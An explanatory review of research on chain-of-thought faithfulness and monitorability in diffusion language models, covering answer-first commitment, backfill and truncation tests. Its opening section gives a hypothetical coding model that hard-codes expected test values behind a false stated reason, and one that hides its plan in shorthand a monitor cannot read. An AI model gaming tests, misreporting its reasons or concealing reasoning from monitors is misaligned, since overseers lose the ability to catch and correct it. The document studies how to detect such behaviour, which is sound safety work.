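# Testing chain-of-thought faithfulness and monitorability in diffusion language models

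## How diffusion language models write, and what reasoning tests assume

Many language models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Researchers read it to learn how the model reached its answer and to look for signs of misbehaviour that the answer alone would not show. They built their tests of this reasoning for models that write one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Diffusion language models instead fill a whole stretch of text with provisional tokens and refine it over several passes, so they may settle the opening sentence last.

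### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how closely a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can use the model's reasoning and outputs to infer specified properties of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. The monitor is a person or a second model that flags those properties.

Reasoning can be faithful or monitorable without being both. Suppose a coding model has to make a failing set of tests pass. It writes that the specification is ambiguous, so it will return exactly the values the tests expect, but it would have hard-coded those values under any specification. The reasoning is unfaithful because the stated reason is false. A monitor looking for rigged tests still catches the model because the plan is in the text. If the model had instead written its true reason in a shorthand nobody else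 could read, the reasoning would be faithful, but the monitor would miss the plan.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from several AI laboratories and research institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring a model's chain of thought can serve as a safety layer, although the chain of thought is an incomplete record of the computation. On some hard tasks a model must write down its reasoning to finish the task, while on easier ones it only tends to. They consider faithfulness tests a rough proxy for monitorability, since the tests do not separate reasoning the model needs to write from reasoning it only tends to write, and most of them use simple question answering.

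### Decoding one token at a time, and many at once

The usual kind of language model is autoregressive. It factors the probability of a text of $L$ tokens into a product of predictions, each conditioned on everything to its left:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

An autoregressive language model runs once over the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A sampler draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, then the model runs again. Later steps cannot change earlier tokens.

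To train a diffusion model, a program replaces a random share of the tokens in a clean passage with noise, and the model predicts the originals. To write, the model starts from pure noise on a canvas, a fixed-length stretch of output positions that it refines together. Each pass over the canvas is called a denoising step.

The example below uses a canvas of ten tokens and the prompt "A box holds 4 pens. How many pens are in 3 boxes?" Its tokens and numbers are invented, but it follows the rules that Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes for DiffusionGemma, an open diffusion model. The tokens that the sampler kept are in bold, and the rest are noise.

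| Canvas | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | river | 7 | the | blue | ; | cat | of | run | 19 | under |
| After step 1 | lamp | who | 88 | **=** | on | tin | **Answer** | **:** | **12** | **.** |
| After step 2 | **3** | **×** | leaf | **=** | **12** | **.** | **Answer** | **:** | **12** | **.** |
| After step 3 | **3** | **×** | **4** | **=** | **12** | **.** | **Answer** | **:** | **12** | **.** |

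At step 1 the model reads the prompt and the ten random tokens, and outputs a probability distribution for every position at once. The sampler then computes the entropy of each distribution, which measures uncertainty. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one token and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two. The sampler goes through the positions from lowest entropy to highest, accepting each one as long as the entropies of those already accepted add up to no more than 0.1. Suppose the colon and the final full stop each have entropy 0.01, "Answer" has 0.02, the equals sign has 0.04, the "12" at position 9 has 0.05, and the next position has 0.15. The first four entropies add up to 0.08, so the sampler accepts "12". The first five add up to 0.13, so it does not accept the sixth position. It then draws a token for each accepted position from that position's distribution, and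 gives every other position a new random token.

The budget exists because the sampler draws tokens in the same step independently of one another. Positions 1 and 3 show the problem. The reasoning could equally well read "3 × 4" or "4 × 3", so at step 2 each position splits evenly between the two digits. If the sampler drew both at once, half of all attempts would yield "3 × 3" or "4 × 4". *One Block Ahead* (2026), a paper on speeding up this sampler, explains that the entropy budget bounds how strongly the positions accepted together can depend on each other. Suppose the other eight positions have a combined entropy of 0.06. The sampler still has room for one of the uncertain pair, and takes position 1 because ties go to the leftmost. It then rejects position 3, since 0.06 plus 0.69 is far over the limit. The sampler draws a "3" for position 1. At step 3 the model's input includes that "3",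 and its prediction for position 3 settles on "4".

Decoding stops when the mean entropy across the canvas is no higher than 0.005 and the most likely token at every position is the same as it was one step earlier. In the example, this happens at step 4. If it never happens, decoding stops after 48 steps. In either case, the sampler outputs the most likely token at each position. The temperature falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over those 48 steps, which gradually sharpens the predictions. Google DeepMind reports an average of about 12 steps for a full canvas of 256 tokens.

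A position's commitment is the step after which its token no longer changes. In autoregressive text, tokens become fixed (commitment order) in the same order that people read them (displayed order). The two orders differ in the table, where the answer at position 9 commits at step 1 and the reasoning tokens at positions 1 to 6 commit at steps 2, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2. This is an answer-first response, meaning that its answer commits before the median token of the reasoning printed ahead of it, which here commits at step 2. The five reasoning positions that commit after the answer are backfill.

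Such text is post-hoc reasoning as far as timing goes, since the model produced it after its conclusion had settled. But the timing does not show that the reasoning had no effect on the conclusion. If position 5 had come out as "14", the model might have gone back and changed position 9. Only an experiment that forces position 5 to read "14" can test this.

### Mask symbols and random tokens

Whether a diffusion language model can revise tokens it has already written depends on the noise it starts from. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that starts from a row of identical mask symbols. At each step it predicts every masked position, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and masks the rest again. With ten positions and five steps, it writes two tokens per step. This procedure is called "remasking",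 which can mislead, since it only masks predictions from the current step. Tokens written in earlier steps never change, because the sampler gives them a confidence of 1 and the underlying equation carries them forward with probability 1.

Dream 7B also uses mask noise. Ye, Xie and colleagues (*Dream 7B*, 2025) initialised it from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model, and let users control the decoding order, from nearly left-to-right to fully random. Commitment order in such a model depends partly on the sampler's settings, so a measurement made under one configuration may not hold for the same weights under another. *RES* (2026) calls samplers "monotone" if they never change a position once it is written, and also cites masked-diffusion methods that allow later revision.

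DiffusionGemma uses uniform diffusion rather than masked diffusion, according to Google DeepMind's documentation for the model. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe a canvas that starts as tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Documentation from SGLang, a system for serving models, also describes a canvas of random tokens "with no mask token". Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* presents random-token noise as a way around a limitation of masked models, in which a word can't change once it replaces a mask. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in the abstract of *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, a study from Transformer Lab, incorrectly call the same checkpoint a masked discrete diffusion model.

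The error barely affects the Transformer Lab measurements, which record the sampler's accept decisions and do not depend on what fills the rejected positions. Where Asaria and colleagues write that a position returns to "masked", it actually receives a new random token. They counted 4,524 such reversals across 600 generations, only 220 of which had none. The median was 2 per generation and the mean 7.5, so a minority of generations account for a large share of the reversals.

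Reversals are possible because DiffusionGemma's sampler ranks tokens from scratch at every step, including those it has already accepted. If later context makes an accepted token doubtful, its entropy rises, it drops out of the accepted set, and the sampler replaces it with noise. To identify a commitment in DiffusionGemma, an observer therefore has to wait until the canvas is finished and then look back for the last change, whereas in LLaDA the observer can record a commitment as soon as it happens.

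### From one canvas to the next

A fixed canvas limits how much a model can write, so most long-form systems decode in blocks. LLaDA's instruction-following version completes its response one block at a time, from left to right, running diffusion within each block. Nie and colleagues did this because end-of-text tokens were so common in their fine-tuning data that ranking tokens by confidence across the whole response produced far too many end-of-text tokens.

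DiffusionGemma generates text on canvases of 256 tokens. When a canvas is done, the model reads it once from left to right, stores the result alongside the prompt, and starts a new canvas of random tokens, which it refines using everything stored. The finished canvas never changes. Generation is therefore parallel within a canvas but sequential across canvases, and a 1,000-token response takes four. Google documents a thinking mode in which the model reasons step by step before its final answer. If the reasoning and answer are short enough to fit on one canvas, they can influence each other throughout its generation. If the reasoning is longer and the answer falls on the fourth canvas, the answer can influence only the reasoning that shares that canvas, because the first three are already fixed.

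DiffusionGemma carries more than tokens from one denoising step to the next. After each step, it uses the predicted probabilities at each position to compute a weighted average of the token embeddings (the vectors by which the network represents tokens), then passes that average through a small feedforward network. The model adds the resulting self-conditioning vectors to its input at the next step. In the table, position 3 holds the meaningless word "leaf" after step 2, but its self-conditioning vector reflects an even split between "3" and "4". Someone reading only the canvas would see noise at that position and miss the guess that the model has retained.

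These vectors start at zero on each new canvas. Only the text and the stored results of reading it pass from a finished canvas to the next. So the channel that people cannot read directly runs for at most 48 steps before it resets.

### Diffusion models in use in late 2026

Most frontier systems remain autoregressive, as Engels and colleagues note, but some diffusion models are now sold commercially and others are free to download. In its August 2026 report, Google DeepMind lists its own Gemini Diffusion and Inception Labs' Mercury as available only through a company's interface. Its comparison of quality and speed includes the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA 2.1 Flash and NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter Nemotron diffusion model, and it counts both families among the open alternatives. DiffusionGemma has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* page describes it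 as ready for commercial use, though Google DeepMind still calls it experimental.

The main attraction of diffusion language models is speed. Google's *DiffusionGemma* announcement claims up to four times faster output on dedicated graphics processors, but lower quality than the model it was made from, Gemma 4 26B A4B. That model is DiffusionGemma's matched baseline, meaning the autoregressive model closest to it in weights, data and ability. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemma 4 26B A4B into DiffusionGemma with less than a tenth of the original training tokens. The converted weights can also decode autoregressively, scoring between the baseline and the diffusion mode. This gives experimenters a second comparison, in which only the decoding changes.

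### The assumption behind the tests

Four kinds of tests examine written reasoning. Truncation tests cut the chain of thought short and check whether the answer changes. Perturbation tests alter the reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, and check whether the answer changes to match. Paraphrase and filler tests reword the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless text, and check whether the model still answers equally well. Monitor-detection tests give the reasoning to a monitor and score how well it infers a property the experimenters already know.

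These tests assume that text appearing earlier was written earlier, and that nothing written later can change it. No one had reason to state this assumption while every model wrote from left to right. If it holds, a truncated chain of thought is a state the model actually passed through before it wrote the rest, and an inserted mistake or paraphrase stays in place because the decoder cannot revise it.

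Monitor-detection tests depend less on the assumption, since the monitor reads finished text and edits nothing. They still rely on it to explain why that text should contain useful reasoning. Korbak and colleagues observe that within one pass of a transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It can return to the early layers only through a token the model has written. Long serial reasoning must therefore go through the chain of thought, which acts as an interpretable bottleneck, a point through which computation must pass in a form people can read. A diffusion model has another way back, because every denoising step returns the whole canvas to the first layer, and in DiffusionGemma the self-conditioning vectors as well. A separate measure, opaque serial depth, addresses how much computation can pass unread this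 way.

| Decoding | Did text printed earlier come earlier? | Can later text alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | No |
| LLaDA or Dream, within a block | Not necessarily | Written tokens stay, but earlier positions still under a mask take account of later text |
| DiffusionGemma, within a canvas | Not necessarily | Yes, until decoding stops |
| From one finished block or canvas to the next | Yes | No |

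Engels and colleagues recorded a case that violates both halves of the assumption. They asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to be given before the reasoning. An autoregressive model would have had to settle the answer before writing any of that reasoning. At step 3, DiffusionGemma was split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 the leading two-digit candidate. At step 4, its top prediction was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the square roots of the endpoints further down the canvas, and the answer above them changed to 8, which is correct. A reader of the finished response would take the reasoning for an after-the-fact justification, even though it corrected the answer. The pens example would mislead the same reader in the opposite direction, because its reasoning appears before the answer but was not written before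 it.

This kind of revision is unreliable. In some runs, the same researchers saw an early wrong answer lock in before the reasoning had converged, and they suggest that correction may require the answer's position to stay uncertain long enough. They also found that where a response ends can be settled before its content. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model predicted padding with near certainty at every position past 55 after one denoising step, and the finished response was 50 tokens long.

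A mistake inserted into an autoregressive chain of thought stays where the experimenter put it, but on an unfinished DiffusionGemma canvas the sampler can overwrite it at the next denoising step. The bidirectional model may well replace the mistake if the surrounding text points to the right value. To prevent this, the experimenter has to hold the chosen positions at the chosen tokens through every denoising step, which is called pinning. Without pinning, an unchanged answer could mean either that the model ignored the mistake or that it had already overwritten the mistake.

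## Whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning

Before altering a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes, an experimenter needs to know how much of that reasoning existed when the model settled on the answer. With an autoregressive model, this has to be inferred. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer "pre-committed" if the model determines it before writing any reasoning, and notes that earlier evidence for such answers came mainly from prompting experiments. In *Drop the Act* (2026), Parekh cuts a chain of thought at each step, instructs the model to stop and answer, and looks for the earliest cut that yields the correct answer. Diffusion decoding allows a more direct record because a program can log the step at which each token became fixed.

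### Order gap and backfill

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, count a masked model's token as committed from the step after which it stays visible and the sampler never masks it again. They rescale the steps so that commitment times run from 0 to 1. If $t^*$ is the median commitment time of the answer's tokens, and $\tilde{\tau}$ is the median for the reasoning printed ahead of it, the order gap is

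$$g = t^* - \tilde{\tau}$$

A negative gap marks an answer-first response. The backfill fraction is the share of reasoning positions $R$ that commit after the answer, where $\tau(i)$ is the commitment time of position $i$:

$$b = \frac{|\{i \in R : \tau(i) > t^*\}|}{|R|}$$

Suppose a masked model answers the question about boxes of pens in ten steps, writing one token per step in this invented order:

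| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | × | 4 | = | 12 | . | Answer | : | 12 | . |
| Commitment step | 6 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The answer at position 9 commits at step 4, so $t^*$ is 0.4. The six reasoning tokens commit at steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, with a median of 6.5, so $\tilde{\tau}$ is 0.65 and the order gap is −0.25. Only an equals sign commits before the answer; the other five reasoning tokens commit after it, so the backfill fraction is 83%.

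A negative gap implies that at least half of the reasoning is backfill, and the fraction shows how much more. Neither measures whether the reasoning is correct. Both need an answer short enough to separate from its explanation, which rules out most code, because a Python function's body and the value it returns together make up the answer.

### How often LLaDA and Dream answer first

Yeom and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 (a version with further preference training) and Dream-7B. Their standard setup has 512 positions and 512 steps, so the sampler writes one token per step. They compared two ways of decoding. In unrestricted decoding, the sampler may write to any masked position. In "frontier gating", it may write only within a window of 16 positions starting at the leftmost mask. The weights, the prompt and the number of tokens written per step are the same in both, so any difference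 in accuracy comes from the order of writing.

LLaDA-8B answered 1,069 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark under two prompts. One only told it to finish with "The answer is X", and the other put "Let's think step by step" before that instruction. The added phrase is meant to make a model reason before it answers, but it raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5%. Accuracy under unrestricted decoding fell from 76.9% to 74.3%, while accuracy under gating hardly changed (82.5% and 83.2%). The benefit of gating therefore grew by 3.3 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 5.1.

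Gating also corrected 59.5% of the errors in answer-first responses to the bare instruction, but only 16.4% of the other errors. This is consistent with early answers causing mistakes but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed, rather than assigned, which responses were answer-first.

Competition problems from MATH-500 produced much higher rates. With 512 positions, 73.9% of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first. The answer typically committed at 0.229 of the way through decoding, around step 117, and the median reasoning token at 0.501, around step 257. The backfill fraction depended heavily on the length of the canvas:

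| Model | 256 positions | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 80% | 77% | 46% | 2% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 84% | 80% | not run | 6% |
| Dream-7B | 2% | 2% | not run | 1% |

On a short canvas, the LLaDA models often fixed an answer early and then backfilled the remaining positions. LLaDA-8B committed about 49 reasoning tokens before its answer on the 256-position canvas and about 317 on the longest one. Dream committed roughly 170 to 215 at every length. As LLaDA-8B's backfill disappeared on longer canvases, the accuracy gain from gating fell from 9.3 points to 0.4. Gating also raised Dream's accuracy by 2.4 to 5.3 points, but Dream had almost no backfill to remove, so something else must account for its gains.

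The 2% figure for LLaDA-8B is a typical value, and many responses were well above it. Even with 1,024 positions, about 43% had at least a tenth of their reasoning backfilled. Settings unrelated to reasoning also affect how often the answer comes first. Yeom and colleagues normally suppress end-of-text tokens so that the model doesn't stop too soon, and with that setting 17% of LLaDA-8B's responses in a GSM8K check were answer-first. Without it the rate was 77%, although this rests on only 22 responses, because nine in ten had collapsed to an answer with no reasoning. Answer-first rates are therefore hard to interpret without the canvas length and sampler settings.

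Findings on the effect of difficulty seem contradictory at first. In Yeom and colleagues' data, the answer-first rate rises from 36.4% at the easiest MATH level to 92.2% at the hardest. But Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, found that LLaDA fixes its answers later on harder problems. They had the model find numbers hidden in a noisy passage, put them into a formula, and print the answer before the reasoning. On a 256-step schedule, the answer appeared at step 10 on average for $X + Y + Z$ and at step 203 for $(X - Y \times Z) \times W$. The sampler writes confident predictions first, and the model's confidence in the answer fell as the arithmetic got harder.

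Yu and colleagues timed the answer from the start of decoding, whereas the order gap times it relative to the reasoning. In Yeom and colleagues' data, answers to harder GSM8K problems committed slightly later, but the association vanished once they controlled for when the reasoning committed. An answer can come later in decoding and still precede more of the reasoning. A late answer also does not mean that the reasoning worked. Yu and colleagues report only one correct answer on the hardest formula.

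### Holding the answer back

Yeom and colleagues tested whether early commitment changes the answer by delaying that commitment. They turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice problems and fixed the canvas layout in advance, with 280 masked positions for reasoning, the words "Final answer:", and one masked slot for a letter from A to D. In one condition, the sampler could not fill the answer slot until step 140, about halfway through. In the comparison condition, they instead blocked one reasoning position until the same step, choosing the position that would otherwise have committed closest in time to the answer, so both conditions held back one early token for equally long.

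| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Answer delay minus reasoning delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | +2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | +2.2 points |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | +13.9 points |

These gains are also evidence that the written reasoning can influence the answer. LLaDA and Dream pass only the canvas from one step to the next, and the prompt never changes. If the model prefers B at step 5 and C at step 140, the tokens written in between must have caused the change. Delaying the answer changed the chosen option on 7.2% of questions for LLaDA-8B, 8.0% for LLaDA-1.5 and 24.7% for Dream. On those questions the written text influenced the answer, though the experiment doesn't identify which tokens did so or whether their meaning mattered. Where the option stayed the same, the reasoning may have supported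 the answer or been irrelevant to it.

Dream's larger gain does not show that it is the most prone of the three to committing to answers early, because it started from a much lower accuracy, which Yeom and colleagues could not explain, and so had more room to improve. Adding an answer slot also changes the behaviour under study. On MATH-500, Dream's answers committed 42% of the way through decoding without the slot, but only 0.7% of the way through, at about the second step, with it. The slot may also matter because it is an influential position. Yeom and colleagues matched the timing of the delayed reasoning token but not its influence, and they suggest delaying other high-impact positions as a stricter test.

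### When the candidate stops changing

A masked model has a leading candidate for the answer before it writes one, and the same letter may remain the leading candidate while the sampler passes over the answer's position several times. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, therefore record two times. $T_{\text{stab}}$ is the first step from which the candidate matches the final answer at every step where they can observe it. $T_{\text{commit}}$ is the step at which the sampler permanently writes the answer. They also compute $U$, the fraction of the reasoning region still unwritten at $T_{\text{stab}}$.

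In the invented trajectory above, suppose "12" became the top candidate for position 9 at step 2 and remained so until the sampler wrote it at step 4. All six reasoning tokens commit after step 2, so $U$ is 100%, compared with a backfill fraction of 83%. The backfill fraction understates how early the model settled on its answer because it is measured from the step when the answer is written.

Kim and Choi applied these measures to LaViDa, a masked diffusion model that answers questions about images. They used a 128-token canvas and 64 steps, numbered from zero.

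| Benchmark and block length | Mean $T_{\text{stab}}$ | Mean $T_{\text{commit}}$ | Mean $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench, one block of 128 | 6.4 | 23.7 | 89.4% |
| M³CoT, one block of 128 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 98.1% |
| ScienceQA, one block of 128 | 1.9 | 12.1 | 96.2% |
| V\*Bench, blocks of 8 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 1.7% |

On M³CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions, the answer typically stopped changing within the first two passes, when almost none of the reasoning had been written. Correct answers settled about as early as incorrect ones, with an average of 98.5% of the positions before the answer still unwritten, compared with 97.1% for incorrect answers. These percentages include formatting, so they overstate how much of the argument was still missing.

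The last row of the table uses the same model weights as the other rows, although the model appears to have learned to reason first. With blocks of 8, the sampler finishes 16 blocks from left to right, and if it divides the 64 steps evenly, each block gets four. The log then has no candidate for a position in the fourteenth block until step 52, so $T_{\text{stab}}$ cannot be earlier, even if the model could have predicted the answer at step 1. Short blocks also put more text on the canvas before the model predicts the answer, which may change the prediction. To separate the two effects, Kim and Choi also record the first step at which the answer position becomes observable. If the candidate is already correct at that step and never changes, the whole delay came from waiting for the block to open.

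Forcing the order lowered the share of responses with a usable answer from 100% to 91.6% and accuracy from 41.9% to 39.8%.

### Commitment in a model that can revise

For DiffusionGemma, the available measurements cover the order of tokens in general. Asaria and colleagues logged the first call at which its sampler accepted each token and summarised the order with Kendall's tau. Tau compares every pair of tokens and is 1 if the left one is always accepted first, 0 if position makes no difference, and negative if the right one tends to be accepted first. It averaged between 0.43 and 0.60 on maths, code, factual and open-ended prompts, a partial left-to-right bias. On structured JSON output it was −0.04, which is practically no bias in either direction.

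These values are low partly because the sampler accepts tokens in large batches. An average call accepted 13 to 26 content tokens on maths, code and open-ended prompts, but only 5.8 on factual questions and 8.5 on JSON. Tokens accepted in the same call have no order between them, which limits how high the coefficient can go. In HumanEval, a code benchmark, 49% of token pairs shared a call. Even if every batch had been entirely to the left of the next, tau would have been about $\sqrt{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.71$. Asaria and colleagues measured 0.43. If an answer and the last line of its calculation arrive in one batch, there is no order between them in the log, but the sampler draws them independently, so neither draw could depend on the other.

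Asaria and colleagues excluded padding from these figures. DiffusionGemma accepts the padding at the end of a response very early, so including it would have pushed tau to about −0.9, as if the model wrote from end to start. They did not separate answers from reasoning, so their results don't show how often the model writes the answer first. Engels and colleagues list as an open problem how often the model writes an answer and then justifies it.

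Measuring that rate would require a definition of commitment that allows for revision. Since Google DeepMind's sampler outputs its top predictions, the most suitable definition is the last step at which the top prediction for a position changed, which is close to Kim and Choi's $T_{\text{stab}}$. First acceptance is unsuitable because the sampler can withdraw a token it has accepted. Suppose position 9 receives "12" at step 1, goes back to noise at step 2, and receives "12" again at step 3, where it stays. First acceptance gives step 1, and the last change on the canvas gives step 3. But the model's top prediction may have been "12" throughout, in which case the self-conditioning vectors would have carried that prediction from step 1 to step 3. A log should also keep the canvas tokens, since they are part of what the model reads at the next step.

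Commitment in this sense is weaker than in LLaDA, because an answer that has been stable since step 3 can still change until the whole canvas freezes. Reasoning that fills in at step 8 could change that answer. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have agreed with it, or the model may have ignored the reasoning.

When most of a long response's reasoning is on earlier canvases, the order gap is positive even if the answer is fixed before the reasoning on its own canvas. Detecting answer-first behaviour therefore requires comparing the answer only with reasoning on the same canvas.

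### From answer-first to unfaithful

Parekh distinguishes three kinds of faithfulness. Temporal faithfulness concerns whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, logical faithfulness concerns whether the written premises entail the answer, and causal faithfulness concerns whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation. The order in which a model commits to its answer and its reasoning bears directly only on temporal faithfulness, so an answer-first response may still be faithful in the other two senses.

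*Beyond Surface Reasoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model solving $x^2 + 2x + 1 = 0$. The model produces the expression $b^2 - 4ac$ and the solution $x = -1$ together within a few steps, then fills in the rest of the working. On simple problems like this, over 47% of answers appeared in the first 30% of the steps. Although the answer appears before the working is complete, the working is valid regardless of the order in which the model writes it, since $b^2 - 4ac = 4 - 4 = 0$ and the only root is therefore $-b/2a = -1$.

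An answer written before its explanation could have been produced in several ways. The network may have evaluated the formula internally and then written down what it did, in which case the explanation is faithful even though it came later. Or it may have recognised $(x+1)^2$, or remembered the equation from training, and added a textbook derivation that played no part in producing the answer. Early answers are not surprising on problems that a model can solve without written reasoning. When Yeom and colleagues told LLaDA-8B to give only the answer, it still got 45.7% of a set of GSM8K questions right. They also warn against treating an early answer as a guess, because every step processes the full question and may follow several complete passes through the network.

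DiffusionGemma's response about square numbers presents the opposite problem. The answer appears before the reasoning on the page, but the model's top prediction for it changed from 9 to 8 as the square roots filled in below. An order gap computed against the reasoning printed after the answer would measure how late the answer settled.

Yu and colleagues found the same advantage on a larger scale. Asking for the answer before the reasoning reduced the accuracy of the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B by up to 67% in relative terms, and LLaDA's by at most 14%. Dream, which was initialized from autoregressive weights, lost about 46% on GSM8K. A diffusion model can therefore benefit from reasoning that appears after its answer, but the size of the benefit seems to depend on its training as well as on the decoding.

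The square-numbers log does not prove that the roots caused the correction. The squares strictly between 400 and 800 are those of 21 to 28, so there are eight, or nine if 400 itself is counted. The model may have used the roots to correct its count, or it may have reconsidered the endpoint during the extra passes while the roots filled in independently. It would help to pin the root of 800 at 26.3 throughout decoding and see whether the answer drops to 6. If the answer stayed at 8, the written root probably did not determine it.

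### What needs an intervention

In LLaDA and Dream, text that the sampler wrote after the answer cannot have affected it, so backfill limits how much of the displayed reasoning could have contributed. This limit applies only to written text, because the network processes all the masked positions in the same pass that produces the answer, and unwritten intermediate results at those positions may affect it. In DiffusionGemma, commitment order alone rules out much less because the sampler can still revise the answer.

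Writing the reasoning before the answer does not establish that the model used the reasoning. Autoregressive models always work in that order and can still write post-hoc reasoning, so a diffusion model that always wrote its reasoning first could too. To test for that, an experimenter has to intervene, either by delaying the answer, as Yeom and colleagues did, or by fixing altered reasoning in place and checking whether the answer follows it. Recording the leading answer at intermediate steps shows more precisely when the answer settled, but not whether it depended on the reasoning. Perturbation experiments are also needed to test whether answers that settle late depend more on their reasoning than answers that settle early.

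## Truncation tests

The original truncation test cuts off a model's reasoning at a chosen position in the text. For an autoregressive model, which writes in order, that position also corresponds to a moment during generation. This correspondence doesn't hold for diffusion models, so "truncating" their reasoning can mean three different experiments.

### The early-answering test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) called their truncation test "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter assistant model write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They then asked the model to answer with none of the chain, with its first sentence, with its first two sentences, and so on up to the full chain. Chains averaged four sentences, so a typical one yielded five answers.

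The score is how often these answers agree with the one given after the full chain, whether or not either is correct. Let $A_n(x)$ be the agreement when the model sees a fraction $x$ of a chain of $n$ sentences, and $w_n$ the share of chains with that length. The area over the curve is

$$\mathrm{AOC} = \sum_n w_n \left(1 - \int_0^1 A_n(x)\,dx\right)$$

Suppose every chain has four sentences, and agreement is 40% with no reasoning, then 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% as the sentences are restored one at a time. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.65 under the curve and 0.35 above it.

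AOC was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy, where the model already scored 96% without it. If an answer stops changing after the first sentence of reasoning, the remaining sentences are post-hoc, meaning they came after the conclusion had settled. Lanham and colleagues therefore took a high AOC as a sign of less post-hoc reasoning and greater faithfulness, because reasoning that is not post-hoc has fewer ways to be unfaithful. They did not consider it proof, since post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and other reasoning can still be unfaithful. AOC also did not track how much reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest AOC, 0.26, although reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point.

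### What reasoning models changed

Current reasoning models write far more than four sentences, and they separate their thinking from their answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) keeps the first $k$ steps of a trace, inserts the marker that ends the thinking phase, and requests a final answer. A second model, GPT-4o mini, answers from the same truncated traces. If it reaches the same answer, the text may be enough to convey that answer, whatever the first model had worked out internally. But the second model may also be able to answer without the trace. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a separate model got many questions right with no trace.

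*OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that some models continue reasoning in the answer section when cut off very early, which undoes the truncation. Training can also affect the result. In *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learns to give the same answers from a partial trace as it would from a full one. This should lower its AOC, but part of the drop would reflect practice at being interrupted.

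*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found a contrast between easy and hard questions. It compared forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 with the judgements of a monitor that read the partial reasoning and reported whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the forced answers were accurate from the start and the monitor's judgements caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved together. The average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond.

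Many recent studies measure accuracy instead of agreement. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing 67.4% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6%. More than 8.6% of the answers may have changed, because wrong answers that become right offset right answers that become wrong.

### Three ways to truncate a diffusion response

A decoding log from Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, shows why the place of a cut and its timing need separate tests. LLaDA had to price 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that. The correct total is 8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64. LLaDA answered 48, and its reasoning amounted to this:

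1. Eight glasses are at full price.
2. They cost 6 × $5 = $30.
3. The other eight cost $5 × 60% = $3.60 each.
4. Together those cost 5 × $3.60 = $18.
5. The total is $30 + $18 = $48.

The sampler could write anywhere on a 128-token canvas. By step 10, it had written the answer, "48", but only the last digit and full stop of the reasoning. It had written the sum in line 5 by step 20 and the "$18" in line 4 by step 40. It wrote almost all of lines 1 to 3 after step 40.

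The nearest equivalent of early answering is a cut by position. The experimenter removes the later sentences of the finished reasoning, holds the prompt and the remaining sentences fixed, and regenerates only the answer. This tests what the model concludes from the partial reasoning. Suppose LLaDA answers 64 after line 1, 54 after line 2 (accepting the $30 and adding $24), and 48 only after line 4. The model reaches its original answer late, so the AOC is high and the reasoning looks as if it led to the answer. In the log, however, the answer came first. The model filled in lines 2 to 4 around 48, so any reader who follows them will also reach 48.

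Cutting by position can also cause the opposite error, making reasoning look post-hoc when it wasn't. Early sentences in a diffusion response can take account of later ones, so the first line may already state the result. A cut after that line would leave the answer visible even if the model had worked through all the reasoning first.

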